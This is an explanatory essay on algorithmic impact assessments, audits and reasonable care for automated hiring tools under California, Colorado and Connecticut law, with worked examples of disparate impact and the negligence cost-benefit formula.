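# Algorithmic impact assessments under US state law: what the rules require and what audits can show

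## What impact assessments, audits and reasonable care are

An algorithmic impact assessment is a document that sets out what an automated system is for, whom it could harm and what safeguards are in place. The organisation that uses the system usually writes it. Several US states require or reward such a document when a business uses software to decide, or help decide, who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Lawyers call these consequential decisions. Impact assessments, audits and reasonable care rest on different evidence, and a business can have any one of them without the others, though legislators and commentators often write as if they were the same thing.

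An employer that receives more applications than its recruiter can read might buy software that scores every applicant and forwards the highest-scoring to the recruiter, who chooses whom to interview. The company that built the software is the developer, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the software to make decisions about people. Each knows things the other does not: the developer knows which data went into the scoring model and what raises an applicant's score, and the employer knows who applied, whom the software forwarded and how well the people it hired have worked out.

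### A forecast, a finding and a judgment

Before the employer starts using the software, someone in its personnel department writes an impact assessment, which describes what the software will do, which applicants it might wrongly screen out and how the company will guard against that. The assessment is largely a forecast, and its author works for the company that wants to use the software.

Six months later the employer hires a statistician, who goes through the records of everyone who applied, counts how many men and how many women the software forwarded, and compares the result with a threshold fixed in advance. This is an audit, which examines something against a stated criterion and ends in a finding. If the statistician had instead fed the software a thousand invented applications and reported how the scores varied, with no threshold to meet, the work would have been an evaluation,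 which measures what a system does under specified conditions. Most audits of software contain an evaluation, and they reach a finding by comparing its results with the criterion.

If a rejected applicant sues under a law that imposes a duty of reasonable care, the court has to decide whether the employer took the precautions that a reasonable employer would have taken against foreseeable harm. The court is judging the employer's conduct. The software's behaviour is only part of the evidence, because software may harm people even if the employer was careful, or cause no harm even if the employer was careless.

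The boundaries are less clear in the literature. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, carried out for accountability. Auditors can count as independent even if they work for the same company, as long as they are separate from the team that built the system. A firm that the company selects and pays counts as an "internal" auditor, so the employer's statistician is internal in this sense. An external auditor has no contract with the company, and so usually struggles to get the data.

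"Audit" also has two separate histories, according to *Examining the Black Box* (Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, 2020). One comes from social science, where researchers have long tested for discrimination by sending out identical job applications under different names and counting the replies. A bias audit of software builds on that practice and tests one narrow hypothesis, such as whether scores differ by sex. Software that passes that test may still disadvantage older applicants. The other history comes from the financial audit, a broad inspection of whether an organisation follows the rules. The engineering body IEEE uses the word in this second sense, defining an audit of software as an independent evaluation of conformance to regulations, standards or specifications (quoted in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, 2020).

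The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that a legal provision that refers to an "audit" may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by an outside body with access to the data. An employer might need only a memo from its personnel department under the first meaning, but might have to give an outside statistician its applicant records under the second.

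Businesses have a stake in which meaning prevails. In a paper, the consultancy Access Partnership and Workday, a vendor of hiring software, favor impact assessments over other accountability tools, partly because assessments do not depend on technical standards, which are still immature. The point about standards is fair, but it also weakens their proposal, because an assessment cannot show that a system falls short if there is no standard to measure it against.

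### Where impact assessments came from

Algorithmic impact assessments are modelled on environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US federal agencies must study how a proposed action would affect the human environment before going ahead, and report the results in an environmental impact statement. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, proposed a similar assessment for public agencies that buy automated decision systems. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) conceded in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that environmental statements had not solved environmental degradation, but said they had made agencies more alert to environmental values and informed the public.

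Under their scheme, an agency would start the process before committing to a system. It would publish its definition of an automated decision system, disclose each system it had or wanted, assess the likely harms itself, and plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was in use. The public could then comment. If the agency left out a system or failed to address a serious concern properly, people could take the matter to an oversight body or to court. The agency would repeat the process on a regular schedule, for example every two years.

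Self-assessment was one part of a larger procedure, and most of the rest involved people outside the agency. Reisman and colleagues thought this essential, warning that without oversight an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They contrasted their proposal with the data protection impact assessments of European law, which organisations do not share with the public and which involve no outside researchers. A private employer's assessment of its scoring software, kept in its own files, is much closer to the European assessments than to the AI Now proposal.

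Canada uses a points-based impact assessment. Federal departments have had to complete an assessment since the Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, according to Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, and users so far include the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A system's impact level depends on its risk points as a percentage of 169, with four levels ranging from "little to no impact" (up to 25%) to "very high impact" (76% and above). Higher levels carry stricter requirements, such as more rigorous peer review and more human involvement in decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct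 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a system scores 130 risk points, or 77% of the maximum, which puts it in the top level. If the department collects 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark. The system's risk score then falls to 110.5, or 65% of the maximum, which puts it in the third level. With 61 mitigation points, the system gets no deduction and stays in the top level.

Departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and they publish the final result. That is more than most private assessments offer. But the score depends on the department's own answers. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This reduces its credit on mitigation questions, but it also reduces the risk recorded on risk questions. As a result, a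 department that does not know something about its data records less risk than one that has looked and found a problem.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Most of these assessments deal with discrimination, and US employment law recognises two forms of it. As the Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids some practices that have a disparate impact, meaning that they fall more heavily on one group although nobody intended them to discriminate.

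If the employer has the software deduct points from every woman's score, that is disparate treatment. If the software instead deducts points for any gap of more than a year in work history, it uses a rule that applies to every applicant. But if women who apply are more likely than men to have taken time out to raise children, the rule will lower women's scores more often, and that is disparate impact. Whether that impact is unlawful depends on what each side can prove.

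The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black workers and applicants. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII, because the statute also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

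A disparate-impact claim that reaches trial now has three steps, according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact. For the scoring software, these steps raise three factual questions that someone can test: whether the score causes the difference between groups, whether it predicts job performance, and whether another way of scoring would work as well with a smaller difference.

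In the same opinion, dated June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel attacks the doctrine as federal agencies have applied it through the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under these guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The Office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, which it considers unconstitutional. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven violated Title VII by throwing out the results of a promotion exam. The city had feared a disparate-impact suit because white firefighters outscored the others. The Office would therefore presume hiring requirements to be job-related and leave employers liable only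 for irrational or arbitrary ones.

*Ricci* does show that the pressure is real, but it also shows that courts already limit how employers can respond to it. New Haven lost because it lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable had it kept the test results. The opinion does not change the statute. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) advises employers that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines. The firm thinks withdrawal would deprive employers of an accepted method, provided by the guidelines, of proving that a test is job-related.

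Federal agencies are nonetheless pulling back from disparate-impact enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent its withdrawal of the guidelines to the White House for review. An employer that uses a scoring tool now faces more legal risk from applicants and the states than from federal agencies.

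### Four questions to ask of any assessment

Whatever a statute calls an assessment, readers can ask whether it was done, whether it is complete, whether its claims are true, and whether it changed anything. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

A dated file shows that the employer did an assessment. A lawyer can check whether the file is complete by comparing its headings with the list of contents in the rule, without seeing the software. Checking whether the file's statements are true requires the applicant records, access to the software, or both. For example, a reader cannot tell from the file alone whether the sentence "we tested the software and found no difference between men and women" is correct.

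An audit can meet a formal standard and still give an inaccurate picture of the software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples, and concludes that all five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard, ASB 018. The standard's drafters wanted each laboratory to find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. The audits avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions, and the reports left out details that an outsider would need to verify them. Much of the problem was the standard's wording, because a laboratory told to "address" or "consider" a subject can comply with little or no testing. Five reports are a small sample, and DNA analysis differs greatly from recruitment, but rules about hiring software can use the same verbs.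 In at least one federal case, the judge counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting the software's output.

An assessment can be complete and accurate without changing what an employer does. It might lead the employer to drop the deduction for gaps in work history, choose another product, or give the recruiter a sample of low-scoring applications to read, but there is little evidence on whether assessments have such effects. In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK could find no published case study of either the Canadian questionnaire or the AI Now process in use, so they could not judge whether these alter decisions. Audits have a longer but uneven record. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with examples from journalism, government and consultancy, and concluded that only some audits led to the accountability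 the auditors sought.

One successful audit, "Gender Shades", tested three commercial systems that classified faces by sex and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. When researchers repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions that reduced error for that group by 17.7% to 30.4%. The researchers thought that naming the companies and testing competitors side by side mattered. An assessment kept in an employer's private files creates neither public nor competitive pressure.

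### The law in December 2026

No national standard sets out which of these documents an employer must produce. Title VII applies nationwide but does not require an assessment or an audit, and the few states that have legislated impose different duties. California requires a risk assessment, its name for an impact assessment, before a business uses automated tools in hiring, while Connecticut requires employers only to tell applicants that such a tool is in use, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026). New York City requires bias audits under a local law that few employers have followed. Colorado passed the broadest act in 2024, with duties to assess impact and take reasonable care, but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, relies on notices and explanations to the people affected.

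## What the state rules require in a written assessment

California's rules require the fullest written assessment of any state rules that cover hiring. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), so they treat scoring a job applicant as a use of personal information that may put the applicant's privacy at risk, with discrimination as one possible harm. The agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They apply to for-profit businesses above a certain size, for example those with annual revenue of more than about $26.6 million. The act counts Californians who apply for a job as consumers, while most state privacy laws exclude applicants.

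### When California requires an assessment

Section 7150 of the rules requires a risk assessment for six activities. Three are selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive personal information, and using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to make a significant decision about someone. Two more are making automated inferences about people based on systematic observation of them as applicants, workers or students, and making such inferences based on a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a health clinic. The last is using personal information to train certain technologies, including facial recognition.

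Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and pay, or health care. The agency's first proposal also included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods, but the agency removed them. Hiring is still covered, and one example in section 7150 is a business that plans to videotape job interviews and use emotion-recognition software to decide whom to hire.

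The definition of ADMT limits the rules more than the list of decisions does. The proposal covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, meaning that the business acts on the output without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency made the change to concentrate on higher-risk uses and to make the rules simpler for businesses to follow.

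Suppose 4,000 Californians apply to the employer each year, and the software forwards the 600 with the highest scores to the recruiter. Nobody reads the other 3,400 applications. The employer rejects those people on their scores alone, so it needs a risk assessment. If the recruiter instead read all 4,000 applications beside their scores, with the authority to overrule the ranking, the same software could fall outside the definition, even if the recruiter nearly always followed the ranking. The proposed wording would still have covered the software.

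The trigger for systematic observation applies regardless of who makes the decision. An employer that uses software to infer applicants' reliability from continuous monitoring during a trial shift must assess the risks even if a manager makes every hiring decision.

A business must finish its assessment before it starts a new activity on the list. For activities that began before 2026 and continue, it has until December 31, 2027. An employer that began using its scoring software on March 1, 2025, could score more than 11,000 applicants before it had to complete an assessment. It would then have nearly three years of records on whom the software rejected, but the rules would not require it to examine them.

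### California's form, filled in

Section 7152 lists nine items that a risk assessment must cover and leaves the layout to the business. The table gives entries the employer could write for software it plans to start using on March 1, 2027. The last column shows whether the item must appear in the "risk assessment report", the document that the agency can ask to see.

| Item in section 7152 | What the employer could write | Required in the report? |
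|---|---|---|
| 1. The purpose, in specific terms | To rank applicants by predicted job performance, so that one recruiter can read 600 applications a year instead of 4,000 | Yes |
| 2. The categories of personal information, including sensitive ones, and the minimum needed | Work history, education, and answers to twelve screening questions; nothing sensitive; the software uses all of it | Yes |
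| 3. How the processing will work: collection, retention, contact with consumers, numbers affected, disclosures, recipients, and the logic and use of the ADMT | Online applications, kept for four years; about 4,000 Californians a year; a privacy notice on the application page; data shared with the vendor. The software compares each applicant with past hires and gives a score from 0 to 100. The recruiter sees the top 15%. The method assumes that good future workers will resemble past ones | Yes |
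| 4. The benefits | Quicker replies to applicants and less work for the recruiter | No |
| 5. The negative impacts on consumers' privacy, with their sources and causes | Lower scores for some groups, because past hires were mostly men | No |
| 6. The safeguards | Encryption; access for personnel staff only; a promise in the vendor's contract that the software does not discriminate; yearly training for the recruiter | Yes |
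| 7. Whether the business will go ahead | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Who supplied the information | The head of recruitment and the vendor's account manager | Yes |
| 9. The date of review and approval, and who reviewed and approved it | February 10, 2027; the vice-president for personnel | Yes |

The form is complete, but nobody has run the software. The form's only figures are a forecast of how many people will apply and the cut-off score the employer chose. The employer has not counted how many women meet that cut-off, checked whether high scorers turn out to be good workers, or tried another way of scoring. A disparate-impact case would depend on the results of those checks.

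Section 7152 requires the business to identify negative impacts, so an employer that suspects its software marks women down can complete item 5 with an informed guess. A defender of the rules could argue that an honest assessor would need data to find out how large the effect is, but the section does not require that measurement. Item 2 even slightly discourages it. An employer that names ranking but not testing as a purpose, and lists only the data it needs for ranking, will leave out applicants' sex and race, which it would need to compare the groups.

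Summaries of the rules often blur the distinction in the last column. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026), for instance, says businesses must "conduct and document" risk assessments. The California Privacy Protection Agency struck that phrase from section 7152. It instead defined a risk assessment report in section 7001 and required documentation only for items 1 to 3 and 6 to 9. The agency states that benefits and negative impacts "no longer require documentation".

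The employer still has to consider benefits and harms, but it does not have to write down what it thought about them. The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, yet the report can leave out both the risks and the benefits and give only the decision to go ahead. In the example, a regulator who read the report would learn that the recruiter gets yearly training but would not learn of the concern about women's scores.

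Employees whose duties include the processing must take part in the assessment, so the head of recruitment has to tell the assessors what they need to know. The business may also consult outsiders, such as applicants, a union or a specialist in bias testing, but does not have to, whereas outside scrutiny was central to the AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal. The people who review and approve the assessment must include someone with authority to take part in deciding whether the processing goes ahead. The report must give their names and positions, except for lawyers who gave legal advice. The agency removed a provision on the board of directors from its proposed rules.

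The employer will depend on the vendor for much of item 3. Under section 7153, a business that trained an ADMT on personal information and makes it available to another business for significant decisions must give that business the facts it needs for its own assessment. The duty covers only facts "available to the business", so a vendor has to pass on a comparison of men's and women's scores only if it has already made one.

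Section 7156 also lets a business write a single assessment for a set of similar activities. The employer could cover warehouse staff and accountants in one document, although the software may predict performance well in one job and badly in the other.

### What the agency took out

The California Privacy Protection Agency published the first formal version of the rules, *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), on November 22, 2024. After taking comments, it published a revised text in May 2025 and adopted that text without further substantive changes. Several of the passages deleted in the revision would have required an assessment to refer to evidence.

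A business that used ADMT for a significant decision would have had to identify "certain evaluations" of it and the related policies, procedures and training. Identifying evaluations is less demanding than running them, but an employer with nothing to identify would have had to leave a visible gap in a document that the regulator could request. The final rules omit the evaluations and mention policies and training only as an example of a safeguard that a business may consider.

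The agency also deleted the duty to explain how the safeguards address the harms identified. In the form above, the employer fears that the software gives women lower scores, and it lists yearly training for the recruiter as one of its safeguards. If the employer had to explain how the training addresses the lower scores, it would find that it could not, because the recruiter never sees the applicants whom the software screens out. The current rules let the employer list the training without that explanation.

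Other deletions had a similar effect. The employer no longer has to address the quality of the personal information it uses, although a model that learns from past hires can be no better than the records of those hires. It also no longer has to set out the criteria it used to determine the negative impacts. When the agency narrowed the definition of ADMT, it removed a suggested safeguard, which was to evaluate whether the ADMT needs human involvement. The agency also dropped all of section 7201, which covered technology that identifies or profiles people from their bodies, because, it said, this would reduce "mandatory evaluation and safeguarding requirements".

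The proposed version of section 7154 would have prohibited businesses from processing personal information if the risks outweighed the benefits. The final version repeats the statute's description of the goal of a risk assessment and contains no prohibition of its own.

The California Privacy Protection Agency says it made most of these changes to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It also cites public comments and, in places, consistency with other states' laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, blames "intense lobbying from Big Tech companies and others". Its litigation director, John Davisson, told the board that the risk-assessment rules had been "hollowed out in troubling ways", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. EPIC had campaigned for stronger rules and is not neutral, but the agency largely agrees with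 it about what changed. The agency repeatedly describes its deletions as reducing what a business must identify and document.

When the agency made its cuts, it kept routine items such as retention periods, headcounts and lists of recipients, which a business can easily supply from existing records. That weakens the case for the cuts, although a longer form doesn't guarantee a better assessment, and a business can answer a question about evaluations as emptily as any other.

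The same rules require larger businesses to undergo a yearly cybersecurity audit, phased in between 2027 and 2030. The auditor's report must describe the gaps and weaknesses that raise the risk of unauthorised access to personal information. An executive must then certify under penalty of perjury that the business did not try to influence the auditor. The rules require no comparable audit of an employer's scoring software. This is partly because the statute required the agency to ensure that cybersecurity audits are "thorough and independent" but required only risk assessments for privacy.

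### Updating, filing and handing over the report

A business must review its assessment at least once every three years and correct anything that is no longer accurate. An employer that approved its assessment in February 2027 would have until February 2030 to review it. If there is a material change before then, the business must update the assessment as soon as feasibly possible and within 45 calendar days. The proposed rule would have required an immediate update. A change is broadly material if it creates a new negative impact, makes a known one larger or more likely, or weakens a safeguard.

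The 45 days run from the date of the change. If the vendor retrains its model on June 1, and the new version deducts more points for gaps in work history, the employer has until July 16 to update its assessment. If the vendor does not mention the new version and the employer does not track results by group, the deadline can pass without the employer knowing about it. Even an employer that hears of the new version must judge whether the harm has grown, with no earlier figure for comparison and perhaps no written record of the harm.

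The first filing with the agency is due on April 1, 2028, and covers the assessments that a business conducted in 2026 and 2027. After that, filings are due each April 1 for the year before. What the business files is information about its assessments, and the assessments themselves stay with the business. The example employer's filing would contain:

- its name, and a contact's name, telephone number and email address;
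- the months and years that the filing covers;
- the number of assessments it conducted or updated, in total and for each of the six activities (here, one, for ADMT);
- which of the CCPA's categories of personal and sensitive information the assessments involved;
- a statement that it conducted the assessment, with a declaration under penalty of perjury that the information filed is true;
- the name and title of the executive who submits it, and the date.

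From this the agency can tell that the employer has assessed one use of ADMT, but not that the use is hiring, which product the employer bought, or whether anyone had doubts about it. The proposed rules would have required businesses to submit an abridged version of each assessment and an executive to certify that they had reviewed, understood and approved all of the assessments. Under the final rules, the executive must be directly responsible for compliance and know enough to give accurate information. Because the penalty for perjury applies to the filing, an executive risks it by reporting an assessment that was never done, but not by accurately reporting a poor one.

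The agency says the shorter filing is enough to show whether businesses are implementing the rules and to support the public summary it must publish. A count of assessments does show whether they were done, but to learn anything more, the agency or the state's attorney general has to ask for the report. The business must then hand it over within 30 calendar days, up from ten business days in the proposal. The report may contain only seven of the nine items, though the agency can use its general investigative powers to ask for more. A business that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $2,663 for each violation, or $7,988 for an intentional one.

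Applicants do not receive the report, but before the employer uses the software on them, they are entitled to a notice that explains what kinds of information affect the score, how the employer uses the score and what happens to people who opt out. The employer may leave out trade secrets. Applicants can also ask afterwards for the logic of the software and the outcome in their own case. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the duties on notice, access and opting out. Francis and Gluck (2025), in their brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, date the new obligations, including those on ADMT, from January 1, 2026.

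### The exception for hiring tools that work

Section 7221 gives people the right to opt out, which means asking the employer to make the decision without the ADMT. A business can refuse if it lets the person appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse without offering an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for the employer's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics.

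An earlier draft set a different condition for the second route, then called the evaluation exception. According to a fact sheet from the California Privacy Protection Agency, a business had to have put safeguards in place and evaluated the ADMT to ensure that it worked as intended and was not discriminatory. The final condition concerns the tool rather than what the employer has done.

One employer might commission a careful evaluation that misses a flaw, and its software then unlawfully screens out older applicants. Another might never test its software, which happens to be sound. Under the draft, the first employer could probably have refused opt-outs and the second could not, but the final rule reverses those outcomes.

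The final condition is the stricter of the two as written, because good intentions do not satisfy it, but it is also harder to check. An employer that refuses an opt-out request does not have to produce a validation study or a comparison between groups, and the applicant cannot produce either. Whether a difference between groups is unlawful depends on whether the score is job-related, which a business can rarely learn from a vendor's brochure. An employer can therefore rely on the exception for years without knowing whether it qualifies. It needs the evidence only when the agency, the attorney general or a court asks for it, and by then an employer that kept no records of whom its software rejected may be unable to assemble it.

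### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a new act in 2026. Neither act repealed the state's general privacy law, the Colorado Privacy Act, whose rules set separate requirements. Connecticut's SB 1295 added assessments of profiling to that state's privacy law in 2025. Both states' privacy laws define profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability.

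| Law | Trigger | Contents | Must anyone run a test? | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | ADMT used for a significant decision, or one of five other activities | Nine items, seven of them in the report | No | The agency or attorney general, within 30 days of a request | Up to $2,663 per violation, $7,988 if intentional |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | A high-risk AI system that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Purpose and benefits; risks of discrimination and steps against them; data and outputs; any performance metrics and known limits; transparency; monitoring | No particular test, though the deployer had to review each system yearly for discrimination | The attorney general, on request | Up to $20,000 per violation |
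| Colorado's 2026 act (SB 26-189) | ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision | No impact assessment; documentation, notices and explanations instead | No | The people affected, through notices and explanations | Falls under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation |
| Colorado Privacy Act rules (4 CCR 904-3) | Profiling with a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact or other substantial injury | Risks, benefits and safeguards; training data and logic; outputs and their use; human involvement; how the business evaluates fairness and disparate impact, with results | In effect yes, for profiling behind significant decisions, by a method the business chooses | The attorney general, within 30 days of a request | Up to $20,000 per violation |
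| Connecticut's profiling assessment (SB 1295) | Profiling used for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Much the same list as Colorado's 2024 act, with risk of harm in place of discrimination | No | The attorney general, when relevant to an investigation | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation |

Colorado's 2024 act would have required deployers to write an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification to the system. Unlike California's rules, the act required the document to include an analysis of possible discrimination. The document also had to list "any metrics" the deployer used to evaluate performance, so a deployer that used none could have met this requirement with nothing to report. A separate yearly review was meant to ensure that the system was not causing discrimination. Deployers would probably have had to count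 outcomes to do this, but the act did not specify what to count.

After postponing the act, the legislature decided to replace it, chiefly because businesses and the governor objected to the burden. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, repeals and replaces the entire old part of the statute, still within the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. It covers only decisions made once it takes effect, and a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

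The new Colorado law covers more than California's in one respect. It applies where a tool "materially influences" a decision, which a score can do even when a person makes the final decision. If the recruiter read all 4,000 applications with the scores beside them, the employer might not need to do California's assessment but would still have to notify Colorado applicants. The notice tells applicants that the employer uses the software, but it gives the employer no reason to find out how the software treats them as a group. An applicant who receives an accurate explanation for a rejection, such as a two-year gap in work history, cannot tell that the same rule rejected twice as many women as men.

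The Colorado Privacy Act rules come much closer to requiring evidence. ANA's *Data Risk Assessments* (2024), a handout from an advertisers' trade body, reproduces the text, which defines a data protection assessment as a "genuine, thoughtful analysis" of each risky activity. The assessment has to demonstrate that the benefits outweigh the risks after accounting for safeguards, a comparison that California lets a business leave out of its written assessment.

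Rule 9.06 adds requirements for profiling. The business must explain the system's training data and logic, including any statistics used in the analysis. If it bought the software, it must name the product and attach any internal or external evaluations sufficient to show that the software is accurate and reliable, where relevant to the risks. It must also describe how it evaluates the system for fairness and disparate impact, and give the results. If the profiling is used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, Rule 8.05 requires the business to update the assessment every year and include a new evaluation for fairness and disparate impact.

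A business cannot complete that document with a forecast alone. It could still complete it badly, because the rules set no metric, sample size or threshold and do not require an outside evaluator. For example, it might report only average scores for two broad age groups. Even then, a reader could question the result, criticise the method and ask for the underlying figures.

The California Privacy Protection Agency took its 30-day deadline for producing reports from Colorado's rules. It also used them as the model for an example in section 7156, which allows a business to reuse an assessment written under another state's law if it adds anything missing that California requires. The agency says the two states' requirements "overlap significantly". The overlap is mostly in the descriptive items. Colorado also requires an evaluation of the system, so a business that wanted to use its California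 report there would have to add one. A Colorado assessment would contain more evidence than California requires.

Connecticut's list, in force since July 2026, closely resembles the one in Colorado's abandoned act, including the request for any metrics used to evaluate performance and known limitations. A business must analyse foreseeable risks of harm and describe the steps it has taken against them, so its assessment will contain reasoning that a California assessment may omit. Neither state requires the business to test anything.

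Neither privacy law applies to the employer in the running example. The Colorado Privacy Act excludes people acting as job applicants from its definition of a consumer, and Connecticut exempts data that a business collects from applicants and uses in that context. The employer would write California's assessment, without a test in it, and would not have to write one for its applicants in Colorado or Connecticut. A large landlord in Denver that scored prospective tenants with similar software would have to evaluate the software for disparate impact every year and keep the results available to the attorney general on request.

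## How testing bears on reasonable care and liability

An employer can comply with California's privacy rules without testing its scoring software, but if a rejected applicant sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested it. Where the law imposes a duty of reasonable care, a court might expect a careful employer to test the software, among other precautions. Under discrimination law, a test is evidence of what the software did and what the employer knew. Colorado based its 2024 act on a duty of reasonable care but dropped the duty before it took effect. California and several other states rely on discrimination law instead.

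### How negligence law judges care

Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law, and a harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant never thought of it. An employer's head of personnel may not have considered that deducting points for gaps in work history would mainly affect women. But anyone who hires for a living could have worked that out, so a court could expect the employer to have foreseen it.

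Courts also consider what others in the trade do, but custom doesn't settle whether a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the masters of two tugs missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and the coal barges they were towing sank in a gale. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". By the same reasoning, an employer could not excuse itself by proving that its competitors also buy scoring software without testing it, though that proof would help its case.

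Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. He reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone on board depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

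Suppose the scoring software has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm to applicants, an expected loss of $100,000. A yearly test, including repairs to any problems it finds, would cost $40,000 and halve the chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss to $50,000. Leaving out the test is negligent because the employer could spend $40,000 to prevent $50,000 of expected harm. The test's cost should be compared with that $50,000 reduction, since the other $50,000 of expected harm remains either way. A $70,000 test with the same effect would not be worth buying, even though it would cost less than the full expected loss.

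For the same reason, each precaution has to be worth its own cost. If a second test costs $20,000 and lowers the chance from 1% to 0.75%, it saves only $12,500. A reasonable employer could therefore run the first test and skip the second, even though the two together cost $60,000 and save $62,500.

These answers depend heavily on the inputs. If the yearly chance of harm is 1.5%, halving it saves only $37,500, and the formula no longer requires the $40,000 test. Nobody can tell whether the chance is 1.5% or 2% without testing the software. Judges and juries seldom attempt the arithmetic. They use the formula, if at all, as a reminder that failing to take a cheap precaution against serious harm is hard to excuse.

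### Where the formula fails for discrimination

In Hand's barge case, the uncertainty was whether the barge would break loose. A deduction for gaps in work history lowers scores every day, but it is uncertain whether the law forbids it and whether anyone will notice. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. If only one in ten such harms led to a payment, the $40,000 test would save the employer $5,000 a year, and an employer that considered only its own costs would skip the test.

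The loss is also hard to value in dollars. If the software wrongly rejects 50 women for warehouse jobs that pay $35,000 and 50 for management jobs that pay $140,000, a calculation based on lost wages treats the management rejections as four times as serious, even though discrimination law protects both groups equally.

More seriously, the formula would permit discrimination whenever preventing it costs more than the victims lose. Title VII does not excuse disparate treatment, however much it would cost to prevent. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact as a business necessity, but saving the cost of a test does not qualify. The obvious way to fix a disparate impact can also be illegal, since adding points to every woman's score would be disparate treatment.

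Ordinary negligence law would give a rejected applicant little help, because courts usually refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. A state that wanted to apply a reasonable care standard to hiring software therefore had to create the duty by statute.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required deployers to use reasonable care to protect Coloradans from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics. Developers owed the same care, but only for risks arising from the intended and contracted uses of their systems. If an employer had used software designed for warehouse jobs to rank accountants, the employer would have been responsible for that choice, and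 the vendor probably would not.

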